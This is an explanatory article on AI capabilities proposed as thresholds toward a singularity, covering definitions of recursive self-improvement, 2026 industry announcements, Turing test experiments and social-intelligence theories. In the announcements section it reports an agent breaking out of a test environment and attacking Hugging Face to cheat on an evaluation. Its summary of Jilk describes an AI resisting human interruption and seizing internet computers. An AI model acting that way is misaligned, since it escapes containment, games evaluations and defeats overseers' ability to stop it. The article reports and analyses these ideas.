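# Which AI capabilities would mark a threshold toward a technological singularity, and how such thresholds are measured

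## What counts as a threshold toward a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. In most accounts, artificial intelligence leads to it, because if machines could build better machines, each generation might speed up the development of the next. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for decades it interested mainly statisticians, science-fiction writers and a few philosophers. In 2026, people who run AI companies began to talk about it routinely, and several announced that the singularity had begun.

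Researchers have never agreed on which AI ability would bring about a singularity. Some have proposed the ability to hold a human conversation, and others skill at handling people. A common candidate today is skill at AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Others think no single ability would be enough, and some expect no tipping point at all. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about definitions, since "singularity", "threshold" and "recursive self-improvement" each have several meanings, and the same claim can be true under one and false under another.

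### Three meanings of "singularity"

Most later writers start from the threshold described by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an "explosion" would occur once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and that people would then hand the problems of science and technology over to machines. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

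Writers now often use "intelligence explosion" for any AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Some economists define the term more strictly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. No real system would reach infinity, but the definition describes a particular shape of growth curve.

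In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) shifted the emphasis from machines to human observers, describing a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Part of his evidence was that science-fiction writers like himself, when they extrapolated carefully, kept running into what he called an opaque wall across the future, because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own. Vinge treated Good's runaway as central but allowed several routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. His singularity could therefore arrive without any AI system designing its successor. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

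The futurist Ray Kurzweil adopted Vinge's term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In his version, according to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), people also escape the limits of their bodies and brains by merging with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. Kurzweil extended existing exponential trends to predict human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break. It would be a break for human life, but the curve leading to it is smooth.

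These three ideas are hard to reconcile. If a trend line still gives good forecasts for 2045, the future has not become unpredictable when Vinge said it would. Good's intelligence explosion also has not happened if the trend never steepens. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection to Kurzweil in 2007. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he also warned against confusing an intelligence explosion with a general economic speed-up. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains do the world's skilled work. The economy in that model doubles within months, although nobody in it is smarter than the people alive today.

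In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collects several dozen terms and definitions from Good onward and finds that most of the terms appear only once. One entry comes from William Nordhaus, who dates the singularity to the moment when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, a threshold that a statistical office could check.

### Four senses of "threshold"

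A threshold is a level of capability or feedback at which the course of progress changes. Writers use the word in four senses, often without saying which one they mean.

A threshold can be a necessary condition for a singularity. Vinge treated superhuman intelligence this way, and thought that without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" instead of a singularity. Meeting a necessary condition is only weak evidence that a singularity will follow, because other conditions may still be missing. A capability can also be mistaken for a necessary condition. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, lists recursive self-improvement as only one of four routes from human-level general AI to superintelligence, along with larger models with more data, new technical paradigms and better coordination among AI agents.

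Calling a capability sufficient is a much stronger claim, because it means a singularity will follow once the capability exists. Good makes this kind of claim when he says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues dispute it. In their models, even AI that fully automates AI R&D may not set off an explosion, either because each new idea is harder to find than the last or because a shortage of something else, such as data or computing power, limits the research.

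Vinge also wrote about "symptoms" of an approaching singularity. These are thresholds in a third sense, as signs that it is coming. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. A sign can be good evidence of an event without causing it, as a falling barometer is of a storm.

Finally, a threshold can be a level set in a policy, at which a company or government has committed to act, for example by adding safeguards or by stopping. People choose this level, and they may sensibly set it well below the point of danger to leave time to respond. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for something like this in December 2026, though he did not name a level. According to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), he wants governments to limit how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that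 of people.

The ability to prove long-standing mathematical conjectures may count as a threshold in one of these senses but not in the others. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model, which Kahn reports addressed more than 370 open problems. This is about as strong a sign as any, because a few years earlier few people would have expected it from a system that was not close to transforming science. The ability is a poor candidate for a sufficient condition, because a proof in number theory does not train a better AI model, and somebody or something still has to choose the experiments, run them on expensive hardware and work out which results to trust. It is not clearly necessary either, because an AI system could discover better training methods by trial and error without ever proving a famous theorem. It would become a policy line only if a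 company or a government wrote it into a rule.

### Critical points and the chain reaction

Some thresholds exist because a process's output drives more of the same process. The standard example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom and releases more neutrons. Some of these escape, while others split more atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. A pile of uranium that starts with *N* neutrons has *N* × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations.

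Suppose two piles each start with 1,000 neutrons, one with *k* at 0.99 and the other with *k* at 1.01. After 100 generations, the first has about 366 neutrons and the second about 2,705. After 1,000 generations, the first has on average less than one and the second about 21 million. After one generation, though, the counts would be only 990 and 1,010, and an observer might well attribute the difference to noise.

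The critical point is *k* = 1. *k* measures the strength of feedback, which doesn't depend on the number of neutrons. The reaction in a pile with a million neutrons and a *k* of 0.99 is dying out. This matters for AI because most tests measure how capable a system is, which is closer to counting neutrons than to measuring *k*.

Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Fermi had an assistant pull out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After the last pull it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The multiplication factor was 1.0006. The climb was slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their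 own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Knowing that a process has crossed its critical point therefore isn't enough to tell how fast it will then run.

Yudkowsky's counterpart to *k* is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability an AI system gains when it uses its thinking ability to improve AI. He describes a return well below one as an "intelligence fizzle", in which the easy discoveries run out and smarter machines are hardly worth building. If the return is slightly above one, he expects the world economy to speed up over a period that gives people some chance to react. If it is far above one, he expects an intelligence explosion. He uses the pile as an illustration and says he is not arguing by analogy. Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical because he understood uranium atoms, but nobody understands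 the design of minds nearly that well.

A nuclear chain reaction's critical point also differs from the one for AI because passing it does not make the doubling time keep shrinking. With *k* fixed at 1.01, the number of neutrons doubles about every 70 generations, which is ordinary exponential growth. Much of the argument about AI concerns growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up in this way without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Their critical point separates growth with shrinking doubling times from growth without them, so a field can be below it and still be advancing quickly.

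### Three uses of "recursive self-improvement"

This kind of feedback in AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, as long as each round's improvements add to the capacity for the next. The name is misleading because it suggests a program rewriting its own code.

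People use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for feedback loops of different strengths. In an informal 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, distinguish three uses and explain why they have given up "RSI" as a technical term.

Under the loosest definition, any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development counts. An assistant that saves an AI engineer an hour a week would qualify. Cunningham and colleagues observe that definitions this broad also cover almost any technology in history that has helped people improve it. The note places Elon Musk among those who use the loosest definition.

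Others, among them the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, use the term only when the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A third group reserves it for full autonomy. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote of an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and added that "we are not there yet".

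The second and third of these thresholds are independent of each other. A research laboratory with no people in it could still slow down if good ideas became scarce faster than its AI researchers improved. Progress could also go faster than exponentially while thousands of people still worked on it. Clark uses the term in two ways, a "maximalist" one in which an AI system designs its own successor and a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI companies begins to compound.

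### The announcements of 2026

Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" argued that the takeoff had already started. Fortune (2025) noted that he was not yet describing fully automated self-improvement, and that some readers accused him of hype. In January 2026 Musk said that "we have entered the singularity", and in July Altman said that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity.

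The August 2026 Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* set these statements side by side and defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. On the loosest use of recursive self-improvement (RSI), that moment had clearly come, because AI was already helping to build AI. Clark said in October that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. But saying that AI helps to build AI is a much more modest claim than the word "singularity" suggests.

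On the strictest use, the announcements were premature. Axios reported in the same article that the industry had not achieved full RSI and that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. The middle use requires growth to be faster than exponential, and neither Musk nor Altman offered a measurement that would show this. Altman described the change as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point, which, taken literally, does not meet the middle use. Musk based his August claim on AI being "already superhuman at many things", which describes how capable the systems are but not how strong the feedback is. Hassabis's foothills are easiest to read as a claim that there are signs a singularity is near, without specifying how fast progress will become.

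Clark went further than Hassabis in an October lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund, saying that the singularity "has now begun" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). Four months earlier, he and Favaro had written that recursive self-improvement had not arrived. The two statements are compatible because Clark followed Vinge in the lecture and used "singularity" to mean scientific progress too fast for people to keep up with. His evidence was AI's work in mathematics, biology and laboratory robotics. That work shows AI contributing at the frontier of several sciences, but it doesn't show that science as a whole is advancing too fast for people to keep up.

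In August, the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. Their yardstick was business growth. By Kahn's account, the company's new sign-ups had risen 50 percent in a year, and incorporations through its service had more than doubled. But a surge of one-person firms with AI tools would produce these figures with or without an intelligence explosion.

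Altman's July remark came days after an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. *ABC News' OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that the technology could now improve itself. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach did not prove AI had reached such a turning point. He said a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson's test is about control, so a system could fail it no matter how fast AI research was accelerating.

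In July Altman said that humanity was inside a singularity, but in a podcast released on December 6 he said it was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders quotes him describing "full RSI" as a button that nobody has yet pushed, and saying that his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people if someone pushed it was "not super-high". He may have moved from the loose meaning of "singularity" to the strict one, or he may have been speaking loosely both times.

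## The case for language and conversation

For much of AI's history, many people treated ordinary conversation as the mark of general intelligence. The idea goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 found the question "can machines think?" too vague to answer and proposed a game instead. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart.

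Turing chose conversation because it lets a judge ask about anything. One question might call for a chess move and the next for a line of poetry. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has only learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

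Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a separate forecast, not the pass mark people often take it for. At that rate, judges would still identify the machine most of the time.

Researchers later called problems like this "AI-complete", meaning that solving one would require solving all of AI. Translation shows why language seemed to be such a problem. In French, the "it" in "She put the vase on the table and it broke" should be masculine, because the vase broke, while the "it" in "She put the safe on the table and it broke" should be feminine, because the table broke. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a translator can choose the right pronoun only by knowing that vases are fragile and safes are heavy. Other sentences require knowledge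 of law, cooking or jealousy, and there seemed to be no limit to what a good translator had to know.

The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete" from computer science, where it has been proved that a fast method for any one problem in the class would give a fast method for all the others. Nobody proved anything similar about language. The claim that language is AI-complete was a guess based on how much knowledge a conversation can draw on, and it would be wrong if a machine became fluent while remaining bad at other things.

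### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near*, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that a pass would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans".

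*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which are far more demanding than Turing's sketch. Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each interview, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A computer could therefore convince every judge that it was human and still fail because its median rank was below that of two of the people.

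Kurzweil did not claim to have won his bet after reports in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. He talked with the chatbot, found it lacking, and posted the transcript. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have put the chance that a machine passes on the bet's terms at 85 percent.

### Jilk's argument from language to an explosion

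Neither Turing's game nor the bet explains why a machine that talks well would build better machines. In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk (2017) tries to explain this by arguing that no AI system could sustain an uncontrolled intelligence explosion without something much like the human ability to use words and concepts.

Jilk's argument begins with two requirements for such an explosion. First, each AI system in the sequence must aim to build a more intelligent successor and be able to do so without human help, since people could otherwise stop the process by withdrawing their help. He calls this requirement "self-sustaining", meaning only that people are unnecessary, not that progress keeps speeding up. Second, each system must be able to prevent people or earlier AI systems from interrupting the work.

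The next premise is that building a successor takes human knowledge, most of which exists as words and diagrams. Jilk asks what a machine would need to use the equations of physics, in which the speed of light appears often. It would have to know what light is. Examples such as the sun and lightning would help only if the machine could generalise from them, and it would also have to recognise the instruments people use to measure light and understand how they work. A programmer could enter the speed of light by hand, but the same difficulty would arise for every other term in the equations.

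A machine that couldn't learn from people in this way would have to rediscover much of what they know. Jilk notes that humans had the necessary mental abilities for about 100,000 years before they came close to building AI. He expects a machine to be faster, but it would still have to find out by trial and error how objects move, how to refine minerals and eventually how to make semiconductors, without knowing in advance that it needed any of these. He thinks training in a simulated world would not save much time, because simulations leave out the complexity of the real one. He admits there might be an enormous shortcut, but sees no evidence of one.

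The requirement to resist interruption leads to the same conclusion, because people who wanted to stop an AI system would plan, bluff and look for whatever it had failed to understand. As an example of such trickery, Jilk cites the care the Allies took in the Second World War to hide that they had broken the German Enigma code. A system that knew people only through simple statistics of their past behaviour would fall for this kind of deception.

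In Jilk's view, both requirements call for a "conceptual-linguistic faculty", which he describes as combining two kinds of mental representation. Words are discrete symbols. "Semantic contents" are the blurred, overlapping traces that experience leaves, such as everything a person has seen, heard and smelt in banks. A concept joins the two so that each can call up the other. The sight of a marble lobby brings the word "bank" to mind, and hearing the word brings back the lobby, or thoughts of a mortgage, depending on the context. People can also use these contents to imagine what would happen if they did something, or set them aside and reason with words alone.

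Jilk says that a machine need not copy the brain to have this faculty, but he rules out databases of facts written in symbols, because the symbols refer only to each other. They lack what philosophers call "grounding", a connection to the world.

He claims that the faculty is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. A system with it would still need a drive to create successors and perhaps a way to handle physical objects. He also thinks the faculty could slow an explosion down. No general procedure can prove that a changed program keeps the properties of the old one, so an AI system could never be certain that its successor would share its purposes. A system that understood this would have the same reason to hesitate that people have now.

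Jilk responds to the objection that an AI system might improve its own software indefinitely without ever learning about the outside world. He argues that such a system would have no effect on the world and could not get more computing power than people had given it. With internet access, he says, it could take over the computers it found there and do devastating damage, but the process would then stop without human cooperation.

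This reply is the weakest part of his case. A system confined to software could produce an intelligence explosion in the usual sense without acting on anything outside it. It would also probably get the human cooperation that Jilk treats as an obstacle. AI companies want better models and buy computing power for them, so an AI system that sped up their research would not need to outwit anyone. His argument works for an explosion that people are trying to stop, but it applies much less to one they are funding.

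Jilk also proposes a way to tell when the faculty is developing. He would inspect the system's mechanism as well as use behavioural tests like Turing's, because an engineer can build a system to pass such tests. Investigators would check whether showing the system an object activates the right word inside it, whether the word activates the right perceptual content, and whether both responses shift with context. They would also test whether the system could follow language when acting in the physical world. Jilk expects any such system to need a period of learning, so he thinks people might get some warning and a chance to intervene.

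### Measuring translation in seconds per word

Translated, a translation company based in Rome, has tried to quantify how close machines are to human skill with language, and describes the result as a measure of the approach to singularity. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* uses "time to edit", which is the time a professional translator takes to check and correct a machine translation, divided by the number of words in the original. The data come from more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelance translators.

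TNW's *AI translation firm unveils 'world-first' timeline to singularity* (2023) reports that the time taken to edit machine translations fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023. The decline was nearly linear, at about a fifth of a second per year, and the translation firm extrapolated it to forecast one second per word by around 2028. A top professional takes one second per word to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes. The firm uses "singularity" for the moment when machine translations take no longer than that.

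If the line had continued, the figure would be about 1.2 seconds in December 2026. But the figure in circulation is still about 2 seconds, which OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) repeated in March. Translated's recent announcements use other measures. *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) reports a blind comparison in which human evaluators rated the company's new model slightly above leading general-purpose models on a public benchmark. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* charts "progress toward language singularity" in errors per thousand words.

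Time to edit may also be unable to reach its one-second target. That target comes from translations that need no changes, but the company leaves out every sentence that the translator did not change, to make different years comparable. As machine translation improves, more of its good sentences drop out of the data, and the average increasingly reflects the sentences it got wrong. Even if only one sentence in a thousand needed correcting, the measure would include only the time spent correcting that one. The company also restricts the data to a few major languages, including English, French and German, where machine translation works best.

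The company argues that parity in translation is relevant to a singularity because translation requires an accurate model of reality, a version of the AI-completeness argument. Its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, also told TNW that machine translation is a good predictor of what comes next in AI. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, was first used for translation, so progress in translation may be an early sign of progress elsewhere.

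The trend doesn't show that translation causes faster progress. Translated suggests that the line is straight because each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources than the one before, and the industry has supplied them. In a runaway process, each step would instead make the next one easier. The measure could not show a runaway in any case, because it bottoms out at one second, which is human level.

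### Machines pass the test

The Turing test itself has given a clearer result. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments, first released in 2025, that used the version with a judge, a person and a machine. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The judge chatted with both candidates at once on a split screen for up to five minutes and then picked the one they thought was human. If judges could not tell the machine from the person, they would pick the machine half the time.

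Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, well above chance, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time. Judges could tell people from weaker programs, because they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 percent of the time. If they had been guessing at random, they would have picked each program about half the time.

Both successful models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and LLaMa to 38 percent. Jones and Bergen argue that the models still passed, because every program needs instructions of some kind. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

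Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5, which judges picked as the human 59 percent of the time. LLaMa again got 56 percent, while ELIZA dropped to 17 percent. GPT-5 is more advanced than GPT-4.5 but did worse, possibly because the games were longer.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to fail to pass as human in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday speech differs a good deal from the written language. Earlier experiments also gave them reason to expect this, since even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions, and they set no time limit on the games. Judges identified the human correctly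 in 17 of 36 games, chose wrongly in 16 and were undecided in three. With so few games, this result is still consistent with judges being right nearly two-thirds of the time. Casual spelling and slang misled them most often, because they took these as signs of a person.

Evidence so far shows that machines can pass as human in typed, one-to-one conversation when they have suitable instructions, but they do worse in other formats. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told AI from human with 72 percent accuracy, perhaps partly because the AI systems' messages were more than three times as long as the humans'. In the speech experiments of *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system to be human 38 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real English speakers.

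Critics of the results have concentrated on the judges. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that fooling ordinary people is different from fooling a trained judge. Rapaport similarly distinguishes friendly conversation from aggressive probing by an expert. Jones and Bergen's data give the objection some support. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions, but few of them tried either. How much a judge knew about language models made no consistent difference, so ordinary familiarity with chatbots is not the kind of training that helps. The two-hour interviews in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet would be a much harder test, particularly if the committee chose expert judges.

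The judges' questions also undermine Turing's reason for using conversation, which was that the judge could ask about anything. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while in 61 percent the judge made small talk. Jones and Bergen suggest that people no longer regard mathematics or chess as a way to recognise a human, since computers are so good at both. Judges were often right when they picked a candidate as the human because it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures how well a machine matches people's expectations of a human, which would explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real humans at it.

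### Do language models have Jilk's faculty?

Jilk wrote in 2017 that no AI system had a conceptual-linguistic faculty. The image classifiers of the time could attach the label "bank" to a photograph, but their labels had little connection with each other, and the classifiers could not produce an image from a label. Today's models come much closer to his description. Their internal representations are graded, overlap with each other, and change with context. Many can describe a picture in words and produce one from a description.

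Language models fit Jilk's account least well on grounding. Jilk says that semantic contents develop through seeing and acting in the world, but language models learn mainly from text that people have written about it. The conversation experiments give mixed evidence on how much this matters. Segersven and Henttonen cite a test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, though, questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to spot the machine. They point out that the models' training data are full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. The results may differ because climbers are better at noticing when a description of climbing is second-hand.

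These tests are behavioural, so Jilk would not accept them on their own. But he also offers a practical criterion, which is that the faculty must be good enough for a system to use human knowledge to build its successors. Language models already do some of this, since they write a large share of the code at AI companies and draw on the research literature as they do so.

Jilk's position therefore has a problem whether or not language models are grounded. If they lack grounding, a system can make extensive use of human knowledge without it, and he was wrong about what such use requires. If they are grounded enough, the faculty he called a harbinger of superintelligence has existed for some time, and people have not lost control of AI research. He could reply that the models have only part of the faculty, and that people are still in charge because the rest is missing. This reply is reasonable,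 but it needs a way to identify the missing part other than waiting to see whether an explosion happens.

### From conversation to research

Machines that could pass a short Turing test have existed for about two years (LLaMa-3.1-405B came out in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025), but people still direct AI research. Fluent conversation was therefore not sufficient for automated research, let alone for an intelligence explosion. Developers have since had to train models to work for hours on one task, run experiments and find their own mistakes, none of which a five-minute chat requires. This counts against the defence that fluency was sufficient but slow to take effect. If models still lacked those abilities when they became fluent, language was not AI-complete in the sense of supplying everything that automated research needs.

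The claim that language is necessary has held up better. The AI systems that now do the most research are language models, and they got their knowledge from the human record, as Jilk said they would have to. But this support is limited, because companies have put most of their money into language models and other approaches have had little chance to succeed or fail. Programs have taught themselves Go without human examples, but the rules of Go are complete and a program can play millions of games cheaply. An AI researcher has to work out what to try next from results that are expensive and often ambiguous, and nobody has shown that a system could learn to do that without language.

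Passing for a person is a separate ability that research does not require. A system that could run a whole AI laboratory might fail the Turing test because it answered too well to seem human. Judges identified GPT-4.5 as a machine 64 percent of the time, but the same model, with the same knowledge, fooled most of them when the only change was an instruction to act like a shy young person online.

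## The case for social skill

Passing for human in a short chat takes only a small part of the skill people use to teach each other, bargain, form alliances and divide up work. Some writers think that such social skills could set off runaway progress, and they give two separate arguments. The evolutionary argument is that social life made human intelligence take off and could do the same for machines. The argument from power is that a system skilled with people could get money, allies and influence, and use them to obtain whatever else it lacked. Either argument could be right without the other, because a machine might be brilliant at manipulating people wherever its intelligence came from, and a society of machines might become very intelligent without influencing any people.

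### Group living and brain size

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that primates became intelligent mainly because they had to deal with each other in complex, competitive groups, a hypothesis that *Influencing cognitive performance via social interactions* summarises. A monkey's rivals may make plans against it, while the fruit tree it feeds from does not. If cleverer monkeys leave more offspring, every monkey's rivals become cleverer too, and the pressure to be clever continues.

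The anthropologist Robin Dunbar made the idea measurable by finding that primate species with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Extending this trend to humans gives a group size of about 150, known as Dunbar's number. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* defends a strict version of this "social brain hypothesis", in which animals live in close-knit groups to solve a practical problem, such as avoiding predators, and need big brains to hold those groups together.

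The correlation between group size and neocortex size is disputed. According to *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, several studies have found no significant relationship between the two, and most replication attempts have reused the same brain data. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains*, a paper on African mole-rats, cites newer analyses of many more primate species that also challenge the social brain hypothesis.

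Even a solid correlation would not show that group living makes animals cleverer in general. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 lemurs from six species. Those from species with larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one. If AI systems followed the same pattern, training them to outwit each other would make them better at that, but they would have to learn to run experiments some other way.

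### Learning from others

Comparisons of humans with apes point to a more specific social ability. *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reported a long series of tests given to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half, who had not yet learnt to read or gone to school. The children and the chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world, and the children were ahead of both ape species only in dealing with the social world. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead in both.

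Herrmann and colleagues take this as support for their "cultural intelligence hypothesis", the idea that humans have special skills for exchanging knowledge within a group. On this view, human adults far surpass chimpanzees at physical problems because they have spent years learning from other people. By the same reasoning, a machine could start with modest abilities and still go far if it was good enough at learning from others. Language models partly fit this description because they learn from an enormous written record, but most of that text was not written to teach them and cannot answer questions.

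The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance to cumulative culture, the know-how that builds up through such learning as each generation starts from what earlier ones worked out. Part of his evidence is that European explorers starved in places where local people lived well on inherited knowledge, even though the explorers were no less intelligent than anyone else.

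Henrich had published a mathematical model of this process in 2004, and it contains a real threshold. Everyone in a population of *N* learners tries to copy its most skilled member. Most fall short, by a typical amount α, but results vary, with a spread of β, and a few learners end up better than their teacher. The average skill of the population then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

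The first term is the skill lost through imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from lucky variation. A larger population has more chances of producing an exceptional learner for the next generation to copy. If α is seven times β, the two terms balance at about 616 people. A smaller population gradually loses the skill, while a larger one keeps improving it. For a harder skill, with α at eight times β, the critical number rises to about 1,670. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania apparently lost some of their technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia, but other anthropologists dispute this explanation.

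An AI system can copy a file or a trained model exactly, which brings α close to zero, so even a very small population could keep everything it learned. But a million identical copies that all try the same thing have little variation, so β may be small as well. Adding learners also helps little. With α at zero, going from a thousand learners to a million slightly less than doubles the gain per generation. If *N* stays fixed, skill rises by the same amount each generation. It accelerates only if greater skill leads to more learners, as happened when farming allowed human populations to grow. Henrich's model describes crafts such as making fish hooks and can't predict the growth of AI, but it shows that a society can cross the threshold for cumulative progress and still be far from an explosion.

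### Intelligence explosions as new kinds of society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply this history to AI. They think the usual picture of a singularity, in which a single enormous mind improves itself, is "almost certainly wrong". In their account, every earlier intelligence explosion came from a new form of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate for longer than a human lifetime. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and who was, in their view, less intelligent than the accounting system he worked in.

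Evans and colleagues expect the next step to be a society of people and AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part, and combine the results. Any copy that got stuck could do the same. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and the researchers think large groups of AI agents will need similar roles and rules.

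They use "intelligence explosion" much more loosely than most writers on AI do. Writing took thousands of years to spread, and none of their historical cases compressed years of progress into months. They say the explosion is "already here" and don't estimate its speed. So they could be right about the form advanced AI will take even if AI progress never accelerates sharply. The first step in their sequence also relies on the link between group size and intelligence, which they state without mentioning the studies that failed to find it.

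### Arguments inside a reasoning model

Their newest evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two "reasoning models" trained to write out long working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to these models and to ordinary models built on the same base models. They then had another AI system label what each model did in its working. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to pose a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch to a different point of view. These comparisons are adjusted for the greater length of the reasoning models' working.

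Kim and colleagues then tested whether the arguing helps. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they located a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened it while the model worked on puzzles in which it had to make a target number from a few given ones. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and the model's working contained more questions and disagreement. Weakening the pattern made the model argue with itself less, but accuracy fell only to 23.8 percent. Extra arguing seems to have helped a good deal, while the usual amount contributed little.

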